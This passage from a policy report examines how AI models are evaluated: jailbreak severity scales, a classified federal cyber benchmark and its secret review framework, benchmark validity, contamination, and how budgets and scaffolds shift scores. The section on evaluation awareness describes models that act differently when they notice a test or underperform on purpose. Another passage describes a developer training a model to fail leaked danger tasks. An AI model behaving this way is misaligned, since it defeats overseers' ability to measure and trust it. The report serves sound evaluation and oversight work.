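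That rule would have settled the June dispute in Anthropic's favour if weaker models really could do everything in the Amazon report, because the capability gain would have been zero and the scoring would have stopped there. The rule is defensible, since withdrawing a product achieves little when people can get the same capability elsewhere. But Anthropic drafted the scale and was also the company most affected by the order, so somebody other than the developer should carry out the comparison.

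The comparison is also easy to get wrong, because a tester who already knows where the answer lies can point the weaker model towards it. Repeating a result with that help is weaker evidence of capability than reaching it unaided. In its announcement, Anthropic names the models it tested but does not describe how it prompted them or how many attempts it allowed. A standard for jailbreak severity would have to specify both, or the capability score would depend on how much help testers gave the weaker models.

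Capability gain changes over time as well. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw then would have scored high, assuming no other tool could find it. A model that produced the same output today would score zero, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. The lower score is sensible for a flaw that everyone has had years to repair. A drop is less reassuring when it results from a competitor releasing a powerful model with poor safeguards. Each such release would lower the severity of jailbreaks in everyone else's models, even though attackers as a whole had become more capable.

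Software security offers a long precedent. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, and with two later schemes. One estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and the other helps an organisation decide how to respond given its own circumstances. The later schemes exist because defenders could not work out what to repair first from a severity score alone. A CJS level would probably have the same limitation, since a government considering a recall also needs to know how many people depend on the model and how soon a repair will come.

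*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, in the style of the software rating system. Those correspond to three of Anthropic's four criteria, and Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all belong to the Forum, so this is probably the same project at a later stage. It is still a proposal by the companies whose products it would grade.

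### The classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the order against Anthropic, after postponing an earlier ceremony. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he had worried a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to build the system for reviewing models, so no finished procedure existed in June.

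The order depends on the term "covered frontier model" but does not define it, as Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) points out. A classified cyber test determines whether a model is covered, and the threshold, set by the Director of the National Security Agency, is also classified. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *New AI Executive Order*, notes that this could signal a move away from the federal government's previous measure, the amount of computing used to train a model. A developer can work out its own training compute and know in advance whether a rule based on it applies, as it could under the July version of the FRONTIER Act. But compute is a crude guide to danger, because a modest model with specialised training might be better at breaking into computers than a much larger one. The classified benchmark targets the ability that worries officials,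 but outsiders cannot check how well it measures that ability.

Under the text in the Federal Register, the developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. Agencies must also help organizations such as rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. The designation therefore affects who gets a powerful model first as well as who inspects it. The order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer that thinks the agency has misjudged its model cannot use the order itself to challenge the result.

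The White House said on August 3 that the framework was complete. As Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the order classifies the benchmark and threshold but not the framework, which covers matters such as confidentiality and the choice of trusted partners. Policymakers had expected to read the framework, but a White House official replied that its being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

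Officials showed the framework to a wider group of companies the next day. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms among those present. Even some of these companies thought they had received little guidance, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, although others said this was because the framework would change with the technology. The framework exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, but officials were considering whether to include them. Developers of these models therefore had a clear reason to want to see the text, but Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the preview largely left open-source developers out. By then, a coalition from left and right was asking the White House to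 publish the framework.

### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that opposes what it sees as abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four federal bodies on September 1. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) sets out its case that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release their products, without legal authority or oversight from Congress. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But the government had just used a different power to take a leading model off the market, so a developer might reasonably hesitate to decline a voluntary review.

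The first records arrived in mid-September, but officials had blacked out almost everything on the 132 pages. Marcus, a commentator critical of the policy, could learn little from them beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the identity of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the programme, and the terms on which AI companies join the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse.

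On October 30 the government refused to release any of the records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a small news site's summary of the government's letter and index, lists 30 records totaling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. Another 28, nearly all of them emails to AI companies, identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The government says the lists of partners come from companies' confidential customer lists. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

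The emails listed in the index date from June 25 to September 17, so the government was approving partners for a covered model about five weeks before it finished the framework under which it was supposed to do so. To withhold the framework, the government relies partly on the national security exemption, which applies to properly classified information. In August, however, the White House official had defended withholding material that was not classified. The seven pages may include classified details of the benchmark, which would explain the change. Even then, an agency normally has to release whatever it can separate from the exempt parts, and the government says it cannot separate anything.

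As of early November the framework was still secret, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds among the documents it reviewed.

### Which parts need to be secret

The agency has good reason to hide the test questions. Suppose a benchmark contains 200 tasks and a model can solve 40 per cent of them. If 50 of the tasks leak and their solutions end up in the model's training data, the model may solve all 50 as well as 40 per cent of the remaining 150, for a score of 55 per cent. If the benchmark tests for dangerous abilities, a developer might instead train the model to fail the 50 leaked tasks, which would lower the score to 30 per cent. In either case, the agency could no longer trust the benchmark. A detailed list of tasks might also show hostile governments what American officials fear most, or which kinds of attack the models are good at.

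Whether to keep the threshold secret is harder to decide. A developer that knew the exact figure could tune a model to score just below it. But the companies with the most to gain from doing so are also the first that can estimate the threshold. A large company that submits many models will learn which ones the government designates, and if its own tests rank them in roughly the same order as the government's, it can soon guess the approximate figure. A newcomer with a single model can't do that, and neither can the public.

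It is much harder to see why the procedure should be secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but no good reason to hide how the programme works. The administration's defenders say that national security is at stake and that the document is still changing. Security may justify removing particular passages. The second reason is weak, since agencies routinely publish drafts and amend them, and a company needs the current version to comply. Theresa Payton, chief information officer in the George W. Bush White House, said that nobody really understood what would put a model "in the penalty box".

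In school examinations, the syllabus and the appeals process are public, while the question paper stays secret until the day of the exam. A roughly equivalent arrangement for the cyber benchmark would make public what the benchmark is meant to measure, the rules for running it, the procedure for disputing a result and perhaps some retired tasks. Outside researchers could then criticise the design, but they could not reproduce the score. A second team with security clearance could try to do so by repeating the classified test. Neither arrangement would fully replace publication, because only people chosen by the government could see errors in the secret tasks.

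This case therefore differs from the one in June, because a standard for covered models appears to exist but few people are allowed to read it. Developers without access can't plan for it, and outsiders can't check whether the agency treats companies alike. The decision to extend the secrecy from the benchmark to the whole framework looks political, since the order did not require it. Publishing the framework might not have prevented the Fable 5 dispute, because the order's benchmark measures how capable a model is at cyber tasks, while the dispute was about how well a safeguard held and how much a failure mattered.

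### CAISI's comparisons with Chinese models

The US government has been more open about foreign models. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Lutnick presented the report as proof of American dominance and a warning against relying on foreign AI.

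For the safety comparison, CAISI downloaded the DeepSeek models and ran them on its own computers, but it could reach the closed American models only through their developers' services, which may add safeguards. Some of the safety gap could therefore come from those safeguards rather than from the models themselves. CAISI's choice is defensible if the worry is misuse, because an attacker can download DeepSeek's models too, but it is less helpful to a business choosing between two finished products. Some of the benchmarks were also private, so DeepSeek could not repeat those tests, though anyone could repeat the public ones.

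A shared protocol would have required CAISI to say which of these questions its comparison answered, and perhaps to run both versions. Lutnick's presentation was a political choice. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which both measures and promotes American technology. So a foreign government could accept every number in the report and still want an evaluator with less at stake to repeat the tests.

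## Saying what a test measures

CAISI's comparison with DeepSeek left it unclear whether the safety gap came from the models or from the safeguards around them. Many evaluations of AI systems do not specify precisely what they measured, "much less whether the measurements are valid", according to Keller, Steed and Bergman in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on CAISI's research blog.

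Validity is how well a test result supports a particular claim. The same test can provide good evidence for one claim and almost none for another, so nobody can judge its validity without knowing what the evaluator wants to conclude from it.

### Three kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) notes that an evaluator can directly observe accuracy on textbook linear algebra questions, but not mathematical reasoning. A claim needs stronger justification the further it goes beyond what was measured.

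MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, fails as a test of hallucination, the tendency to present false information as fact. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) points out that counting every wrong answer as a hallucination confuses making things up with not knowing. A model that has to choose between A, B, C and D may have no way to say it doesn't know. MMLU could still be reasonable evidence of what a model knows.

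Internal validity is the degree to which a result reflects the model and not an error or artefact of the test. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), a critique of how researchers test AI agents, cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues that an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of a benchmark's airline booking tasks. This can happen when the right response is to leave a booking alone and the grader checks only the final state of the records. If a real agent passes 50 of 100 tasks on such a test, a buyer can't tell from the score alone how many of the 62 tasks that required action it completed. The number could be anywhere from 12 (19 per cent), if the agent passed all 38 do-nothing tasks, to 50 (81 per cent), if it failed all 38.

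External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test conditions. Many agent benchmarks use a language model to play the customer, because real people are slow and expensive. In an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues that Caban describes, agents' success rates on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. The agents also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, a difference that an average across all customers would hide.

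### What to settle before running a test

The International Network's 2026 guide for evaluators who use existing tests starts with the purpose of the evaluation. For example, a city choosing between bidders for a system to answer residents' questions about benefits also needs to decide which mistakes matter most. Wrongly telling people that they do not qualify may cost them money they need, while wrongly telling them that they do may only waste an afternoon, but a plain accuracy score counts the two mistakes equally.

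Next, the evaluator defines the construct and its limits. "Giving a correct and complete answer, in English, to a resident's written question about housing or disability benefits" is specific enough for a grader to check and clearly excludes spoken questions and other languages. "Knowledge of benefits" is too vague. The guide also tells evaluators to look for separate skills within the construct. Answering a question about benefits takes knowledge of the rules, the ability to understand a badly written question and sometimes arithmetic. If the test measures these skills only together, the city can't tell why a system failed or whether the bidder could easily fix the problem.

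The evaluator then has to justify the tasks. A benchmark may measure the construct directly, measure something related or predict an outcome that matters. Real questions from the city's residents would come close to a direct measure. A law exam would be related at best, and the evaluator would need evidence, perhaps from experienced benefits advisers, that systems which do well on the exam also give residents good answers. The guide also recommends a baseline, such as the score the city's staff get on the same test. A system that scores 85 per cent does worse than the staff if they get 95 per cent, but better if they get 70.

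If every bidder scores 98 or 99 per cent, the test is saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the good from the very good. A test that everybody fails is no more useful for choosing between bidders. The guide advises evaluators to check the quality of the items by reading some of them, making sure there are enough and preferring a varied set. Five hundred questions generated from one template could all share the template's mistake.

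The last of these checks is for contamination, which means that test items were in the model's training data, so the score partly measures the model's memory of them.

The Network wants evaluators to write down what they expect each benchmark to measure before they run it. It also describes preregistration as best practice, meaning that evaluators agree on the experiments, and even draft the report, before they start working on the model. This makes it harder to run a test of exam knowledge, see an impressive score and only then decide that it measured reasoning. But the guide sets no minimum for most of these checks, so two evaluators could follow it conscientiously and still disagree about whether a benchmark was varied enough.

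### How far practice falls short

Several of the guide's instructions on constructs match, almost word for word, a checklist in *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which was drawn up after a review of language-model benchmarks. The researchers began with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 experts then chose 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was said to measure, which tasks it used, how answers were scored and how the paper defended its claims.

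| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The authors define what they are measuring | 78.2% |
| The authors present evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| The authors use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| The tasks are complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Although 78.2 per cent of the benchmarks had a definition, the reviewers judged that 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, so only about 41 per cent of all the benchmarks had a definition that experts would widely accept. Many benchmarks also took at least some of their questions from whatever data was easily available. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model copes with larger numbers.

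These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without presenting them at a conference, and it can't show whether government evaluators use better tests than the typical academic benchmark.

Prandi and colleagues examined whether six popular benchmarks cover the 13 capabilities and nine propensities listed in the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. They used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from the benchmarks, after checking its judgement against that of human experts on 597 questions. They found no questions about evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research, the abilities most relevant to losing control of an AI system. Five questions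 concerned autonomy, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 31 concerned offensive cyber skills. Another 813 concerned misalignment with human intent, but most of these came from philosophy exams and tested knowledge of ethical theories, which doesn't show whether a model will follow its instructions.

The study shows that a developer can't use high scores on these general benchmarks as evidence that a model is under control, but it doesn't show that no suitable tests existed. The researchers left out coding benchmarks and a biosecurity test that both OpenAI and Anthropic had used, and their six benchmarks included no specialised cyber tests such as *CyberGym*. Caban nevertheless cites the result as covering "the entire public benchmark corpus", which is a small failure of external validity.

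Caban's survey, published in August 2026, covers 55 papers on agent evaluation and related methods, 26 of which reported no measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance. The correction matters because graders can agree often without exercising any judgement. Suppose two graders each pass 90 per cent of answers at random. They will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of them. If real graders with the same pass rates agree on 85 per cent, Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, is only (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. Caban cites a study by Gurram in which a program that looked for particular strings of text scored about 0.05 against human graders. A language model acting as judge scored 0.57, and two people scored 0.84 against each other.

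Caban picked the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the share without such a measure may be lower across the field. Some also used a fixed program as the grader, with no second grader to compare it with. That is less worrying when the program checks something clear-cut, such as whether repaired code runs, but as the airline benchmark shows, somebody should still check that a pass means success. Caban had three language models repeat the classification of the papers. They largely agreed on whether a paper reported a corrected measure, but much less on whether it had used the right one. About one in ten of the quotations they gave as evidence did not appear in the paper.

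Caban also argues that validity losses multiply. If the tasks preserve 70 per cent of the valid signal, the simulated customers 80 per cent and the grading 75 per cent, the test retains 42 per cent (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). The 42 per cent is hard to take literally, because Caban measures the three losses in different ways and presents the formula as a heuristic. But the reasoning is sound, because careful grading cannot make up for tasks that measure the wrong thing.

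### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, led Apollo Research to discount its own results for Claude 4.6. It threatens external validity because ordinary users do not supply the clues that reveal a test.

The International Network asks evaluators to report any remarks a model makes about being tested and to discuss how they might affect the result. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 4 of 100 trials, but never in the 60 trials where it remarks that the situation looks like a test. Its violation rate in the other 40 trials is then 10 per cent. An official who saw only the overall rate of 4 per cent might badly underestimate how often the model would break the rule in use. Even 10 per cent could be too low, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it. The Network says that measuring this unstated awareness is an open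 research problem.

Evaluation awareness undermines reassuring results more than alarming ones. A model that notices a test can behave well or do badly on purpose because of it, but it can't demonstrate an ability it lacks, such as breaking into a computer. An alarming result about behaviour needs more care than one about ability, since a model may misbehave because it takes an artificial scenario for fiction. More realistic tests should contain fewer clues, but evaluators have no reliable way to confirm that a capable model did not notice the test.

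### Public questions that leak

Contamination can occur even if developers act in good faith. People copy public test questions into articles, forums and other datasets, and developers then collect the copies along with the rest of the web. Bean and colleagues also describe a subtler form. When a benchmark is popular, developers keep the training methods that raise its scores, so models gradually become specialised in that benchmark even if they have never seen the questions.

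Evaluators can check for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and seeing whether the score falls. Researchers did this with GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, and models did significantly worse on the new questions. Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely reason. The comparison only works if the new questions are no harder than the old ones. Benchmark designers can also keep some questions private or include a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it. The string doesn't help if somebody copies the questions without it. Keller and colleagues still list how to measure overlap between training and test data as an open question.

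A more direct answer is to use questions that developers could not have seen. In July, NIST (2026) announced a programme to do this, the AI Technology Evaluation. Organisations with unpublished data submit a dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST tests the models in a closed environment and scores them all the same way. Data providers learn how well leading models do on the task they submitted, and developers learn how their models compare with others. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

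The programme is voluntary and still very small. It began with results from a single model, according to NIST's *Overview & Road Map* (2026), and has four planned phases but no dates for them. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests, some using sensitive but unclassified government data. It also plans a public leaderboard that will show each score with its uncertainty.

Unseen data should make contamination much less likely, but it may not stay unseen. If a developer refused to hand over its model, NIST could test the model only by sending the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could read them. A developer could also fit its model to the hidden questions without reading them, by submitting many versions and keeping whichever scored best. Secrecy also doesn't improve construct validity, which outsiders will find as hard to judge here as with the classified cyber benchmark.

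### Studies of what people can do with AI

An uplift study needs the same kinds of validity as a benchmark, but it measures people, who may drop out, talk to one another or break the study's rules. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, also requires sound statistics and enough openness for others to check the work.

| Requirement | What a researcher can conclude if the study meets it | What remains if it does not |
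|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | People got better at the skill in question | Scores rose |
| Internal validity | Access to the AI caused the difference | The groups differed |
| External validity | The effect should hold for specified other people, tasks and settings | It held for these participants, on this task, with this model |
| Statistical validity | The effect is probably real and close to the estimated size | The effect may be a fluke, or the study may have missed a real one |
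| Transparency and repeatability | Others can check the finding | Readers have to trust the researchers |

Strength in one row can't make up for weakness in another. For example, a perfectly run trial that measures skill poorly gives, in the paper's words, "a credible answer to the wrong question".

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model helps novices with a laboratory task. If 20 per cent succeed without AI and 40 per cent succeed with it, the true uplift is 20 percentage points. But if half of the group assigned to work without AI secretly uses it, about 30 per cent of that group will succeed, and the study will find an uplift of only 10 points. A government might then conclude that the model is half as dangerous as it is. Under the guidelines, researchers should therefore monitor who uses AI. They should also keep to one version of the model, so that an update doesn't change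 the experiment halfway through.

The recommendation on statistical evidence is more debatable. For new claims about what AI causes, the guidelines lower the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. If AI made no difference, a study would wrongly find an effect about once in 200 times instead of once in 20. The paper argues that false alarms would set bad precedents in a young field. But at the stricter threshold, a study needs about 70 per cent more participants to keep an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. Experts in dangerous fields are hard to recruit, and an agency worried about biological weapons may fear a missed danger more than a false alarm. Under the guidelines, researchers should also report the size of the effect and its uncertainty, so the agency could still act on weaker evidence.

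The paper offers a template for wording conclusions. A claim should name the people and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect and its uncertainty, the comparison group and the period, and should add that anything broader needs more evidence. "The model gives novices expert-level skills" does not fit the template because it omits the task, the uncertainty, the comparison group and the period. "Over eight weeks, access to this model raised biology students' success rate on this task by 10 points, give or take 6, compared with internet search" nearly fits, but it doesn't say that broader claims need more evidence.

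Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines produces better studies, as the paper acknowledges. Official guidance is at an earlier stage. NIST opened a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which uses "SI" for super intelligence, for comment on November 24, with comments due February 22.

### Contested constructs

One objection to such standards is that people disagree about what words such as "safety" mean. Suppose two evaluators test a medical chatbot. One counts only harmful answers as unsafe, while the other also counts a refusal to tell a parent the right dose of a medicine. A chatbot that refuses every question would be safe by the first definition and unsafe by the second. A standards body that chose between them would be making a value judgment and presenting it as a technical decision. The problem is common, since Bean and colleagues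 found that alignment benchmarks often rest on contested ideas such as "harmlessness".

The usual reply is that a standard can require evaluators to state and defend a definition without dictating which one. The International Network's guide takes this approach. Bean and colleagues add that when experts can't agree on what a construct is, evaluators can at least say what it is not. For instance, reciting a memorised answer is not reasoning. In the chatbot example, both evaluators could comply with the standard, and a hospital could see why their scores differed and choose the definition that suited its patients.

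The reply works well for a reader who has time to compare definitions. But scores based on different definitions still can't be compared directly, even when each definition is well defended. NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework has the same trade-off. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it helps organisations build tests around their own objectives instead of relying on one test for all. This is more useful to a hospital choosing a chatbot than to a regulator comparing developers.

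Evaluators can often avoid the dispute over what "safety" means by measuring something narrower. CAISI, for example, reported how often DeepSeek's model complied with overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak. People who disagree about safety can still accept that figure and argue about how much it matters. A law that bans "unsafe" models, however, cannot leave the definition to each evaluator, because the same model would then be legal or illegal depending on who tested it. Legislators would have to define the term themselves or state who should define it.

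## Running the test: why the same model gets different scores

Evaluators who agree on what to measure and use the same test items can still report quite different scores for the same model because their protocols differ. Some protocol choices hardly matter, while others can move a score by more than 20 percentage points, and it is often hard to know which are which without trying them.

### Prompts, settings and luck

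GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, is about as simple as a benchmark gets, because an evaluator has little to decide except how to word the instructions and which inference settings to use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks and collects other people's results, compared four popular programs for running the test. Each worded the instructions differently, and their default temperatures, which control how much chance enters a model's choice of words, ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the average score ranged from 74 to 80 per cent. Scores varied by about as much when nothing in the set-up changed, so the wording may have made no difference.

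Wording seems to matter more for agents. Researchers at Princeton University tested 14 models and reported in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that agents often coped with real faults, such as a service not responding, but failed a task when someone reworded the request without changing its meaning.

Scores also vary by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. A score based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the attempt used. Some variation remained even at temperature 0. One reason, according to the International Network, is that the company running the model processes many users' requests in batches, which can slightly change the answers.

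Repeating each task reduces the effect of luck and shows whether an agent fails the same tasks each time. One agent might fail the same 30 tasks out of 100 on every run, while another fails a different 30 on each run. Both score 70 per cent, but a company could safely give the first agent the 70 tasks it can do, while it could not rely on the second for any of the 100.

### How much the agent may spend

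A token budget limits how many tokens (pieces of text, often a word or part of one) an agent may use before the evaluator stops it. Larger budgets used to make little difference, because agents got stuck long before they ran out of tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the security company Irregular found that this had changed for models released from November 2025 onwards. According to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents solved about 8 per cent of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the score.

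At the 50-million limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average, so ten models making five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $35,000.

UK AISI researchers then tried larger budgets in other fields. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares six models' scores at the budgets evaluators usually allow with their scores at much larger ones.

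| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Tasks at a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
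| HealthBench (hard questions) | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. HealthBench is the clearest case where a larger budget didn't help. The gains on the two software benchmarks look small partly because their usual budgets were already large. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25 per cent on the same two benchmarks, but from a starting budget of 1 million tokens. A reported gain from a larger budget is hard to interpret without both the starting budget and the larger one.

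McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit up to 999 answers to a task, and counted the task as solved if any answer was right. This raised scores by 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra answers added 25.2 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when they did not. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker, who can usually see whether a break-in has worked. Someone asking a difficult history question isn't told which answers are correct, and would also have to pick the right one out of several.

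The token budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. UK AISI estimates the length of the longest cyber task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was also about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A government that tracked progress at the smaller budget would have had less warning of the improvement.

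### Two competent testers, two rankings

Suppose two laboratories test an older and a newer model using the same software flaws, prompts and grader. The first works for a bank that wants to check its code cheaply, so it allows 1 million tokens per attempt. The second works for a security agency worried about well-funded attackers, so it allows 100 million. The newer model explores for longer before it tries anything, so a low token limit puts it at a disadvantage. Each tenfold increase in the limit adds 3 points to the older model's score and 15 to the newer one's.

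| Budget, in tokens | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | 30% |
| 10 million | 43% | 45% |
| 100 million | 46% | 60% |

The first laboratory reports that the older model is better by 10 points, and the second reports that the newer one is better by 14. Neither laboratory has made a mistake. The ranking changes at about 6.8 million tokens, where the older model's score (40 + 3x) equals the newer model's (30 + 15x), with x being the number of tenfold increases from 1 million tokens. The bank should probably buy the older model, and the agency should worry more about the newer one.

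A standard that fixed the budget at 1 million tokens would make the laboratories' scores agree, but it would mislead the agency. Reporting the score at several budgets would be better, and need not take much more compute than testing at the largest. An attempt with 100 million tokens passes 1 million and 10 million, so the tester can record how many tasks the agent had solved by each point. This works less well if agents are told their budget and adjust their token use to it.

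### The software and machines around the model

The scaffold around a model can matter as much as the budget. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified changed the score by up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and up to 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking.

The computer an agent works on can also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that began when the company's TerminalBench scores didn't match the official ones. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system stopped an agent the moment it exceeded that amount, while the official system let it go over briefly. Anthropic ran the same Claude model under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, and it scored 6 points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement.

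Increasing resources up to three times the recommended level reduced crashes but hardly changed scores, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, scores rose because agents began to succeed with methods that need a lot of memory. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of standard tools, while others write the mathematics from scratch. The first approach fails on a small machine and works on a large one, so the choice of machine partly determines which model scores higher.

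The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the testers document and match their set-ups. It hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models, but there is no obvious reason they would need less memory.

The company that runs a model can affect its score. Several companies may offer the same downloadable model, and Epoch AI found that scores differed between them for every model it tried. Some companies rejected requests when they were busy, and others cut answers short. One never received the instruction that set the model's reasoning effort, so the model did equally well at all three levels. Epoch AI counted an answer as wrong if the request still failed after three retries. It wouldn't normally do this before publishing a score, so the results show what a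 careless evaluator would get. Newer models had more of these problems, and officials most want results when a model is new.

The largest effect Epoch AI lists comes from the interface that connects a tester's program to the model. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that scores on tau-bench, a customer service benchmark, differed by 23 points between its own interface and a widely used generic one.

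To catch faults like these, the International Network recommends checking that results from the first small trial run roughly match the developer's published scores or those from other evaluations. This helps detect a broken set-up, but an evaluator who stops looking for errors once the scores match will tend to repeat the developer's mistakes.

### Safeguards and graders

A model with its safeguards on may refuse part of a test. Suppose it refuses 20 of 100 cyber tasks and solves 60 of the other 80. Its score is 60 per cent if refusals count as failures and 75 per cent if the tester leaves them out. If its other answers stay the same with the safeguards off, it could score anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent. An agency that wants to know what the model can do needs to run the test with the safeguards off, since the refused tasks may well be the most dangerous. Some refusals are also hard to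 spot, because a model may stop working on a task without explaining why.

Graders can score a model too high or too low. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from many organisations. A scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 per cent, and another benchmark underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17 per cent because it accepted too narrow a range of answers.

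Narrow factual questions help when the grader is a language model. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) asked the grader whether an email contained an API key, a kind of password that one program uses to access another, instead of whether it contained "sensitive information". The International Network also wants evaluators to compare an AI grader's marks with human ones on a representative sample.

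### Same scoring, different prompts

The International Network calls for identical scoring because, if one model's grader accepts a rough answer and another's does not, the difference between the models' scores partly reflects the grading.

Whether to test every model with the same prompts and settings depends on what the evaluation is meant to find out. A hospital that will give every chatbot the same instructions should test them all with those instructions. An agency that wants to know the most a model can do should adjust the prompt and tools for each model, but score them all the same way.

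Epoch AI makes a similar distinction for scaffolds. It thinks that using the same simple scaffold for every model is usually enough to compare them, but that measuring the limits of what AI can do requires leading products such as Claude Code. The second kind of test is harder for other people to repeat.

A model may score highest because its tester worked hardest. A developer that has spent months learning how to prompt its own model will get better results from it than an outsider with a week. Testers could reduce this problem by giving every model the same amount of effort, such as the same number of working days and trial runs, instead of the same prompt. That would make the comparison fairer, but it wouldn't guarantee that testers had found the best each model could do.

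### How to elicit a model's best performance

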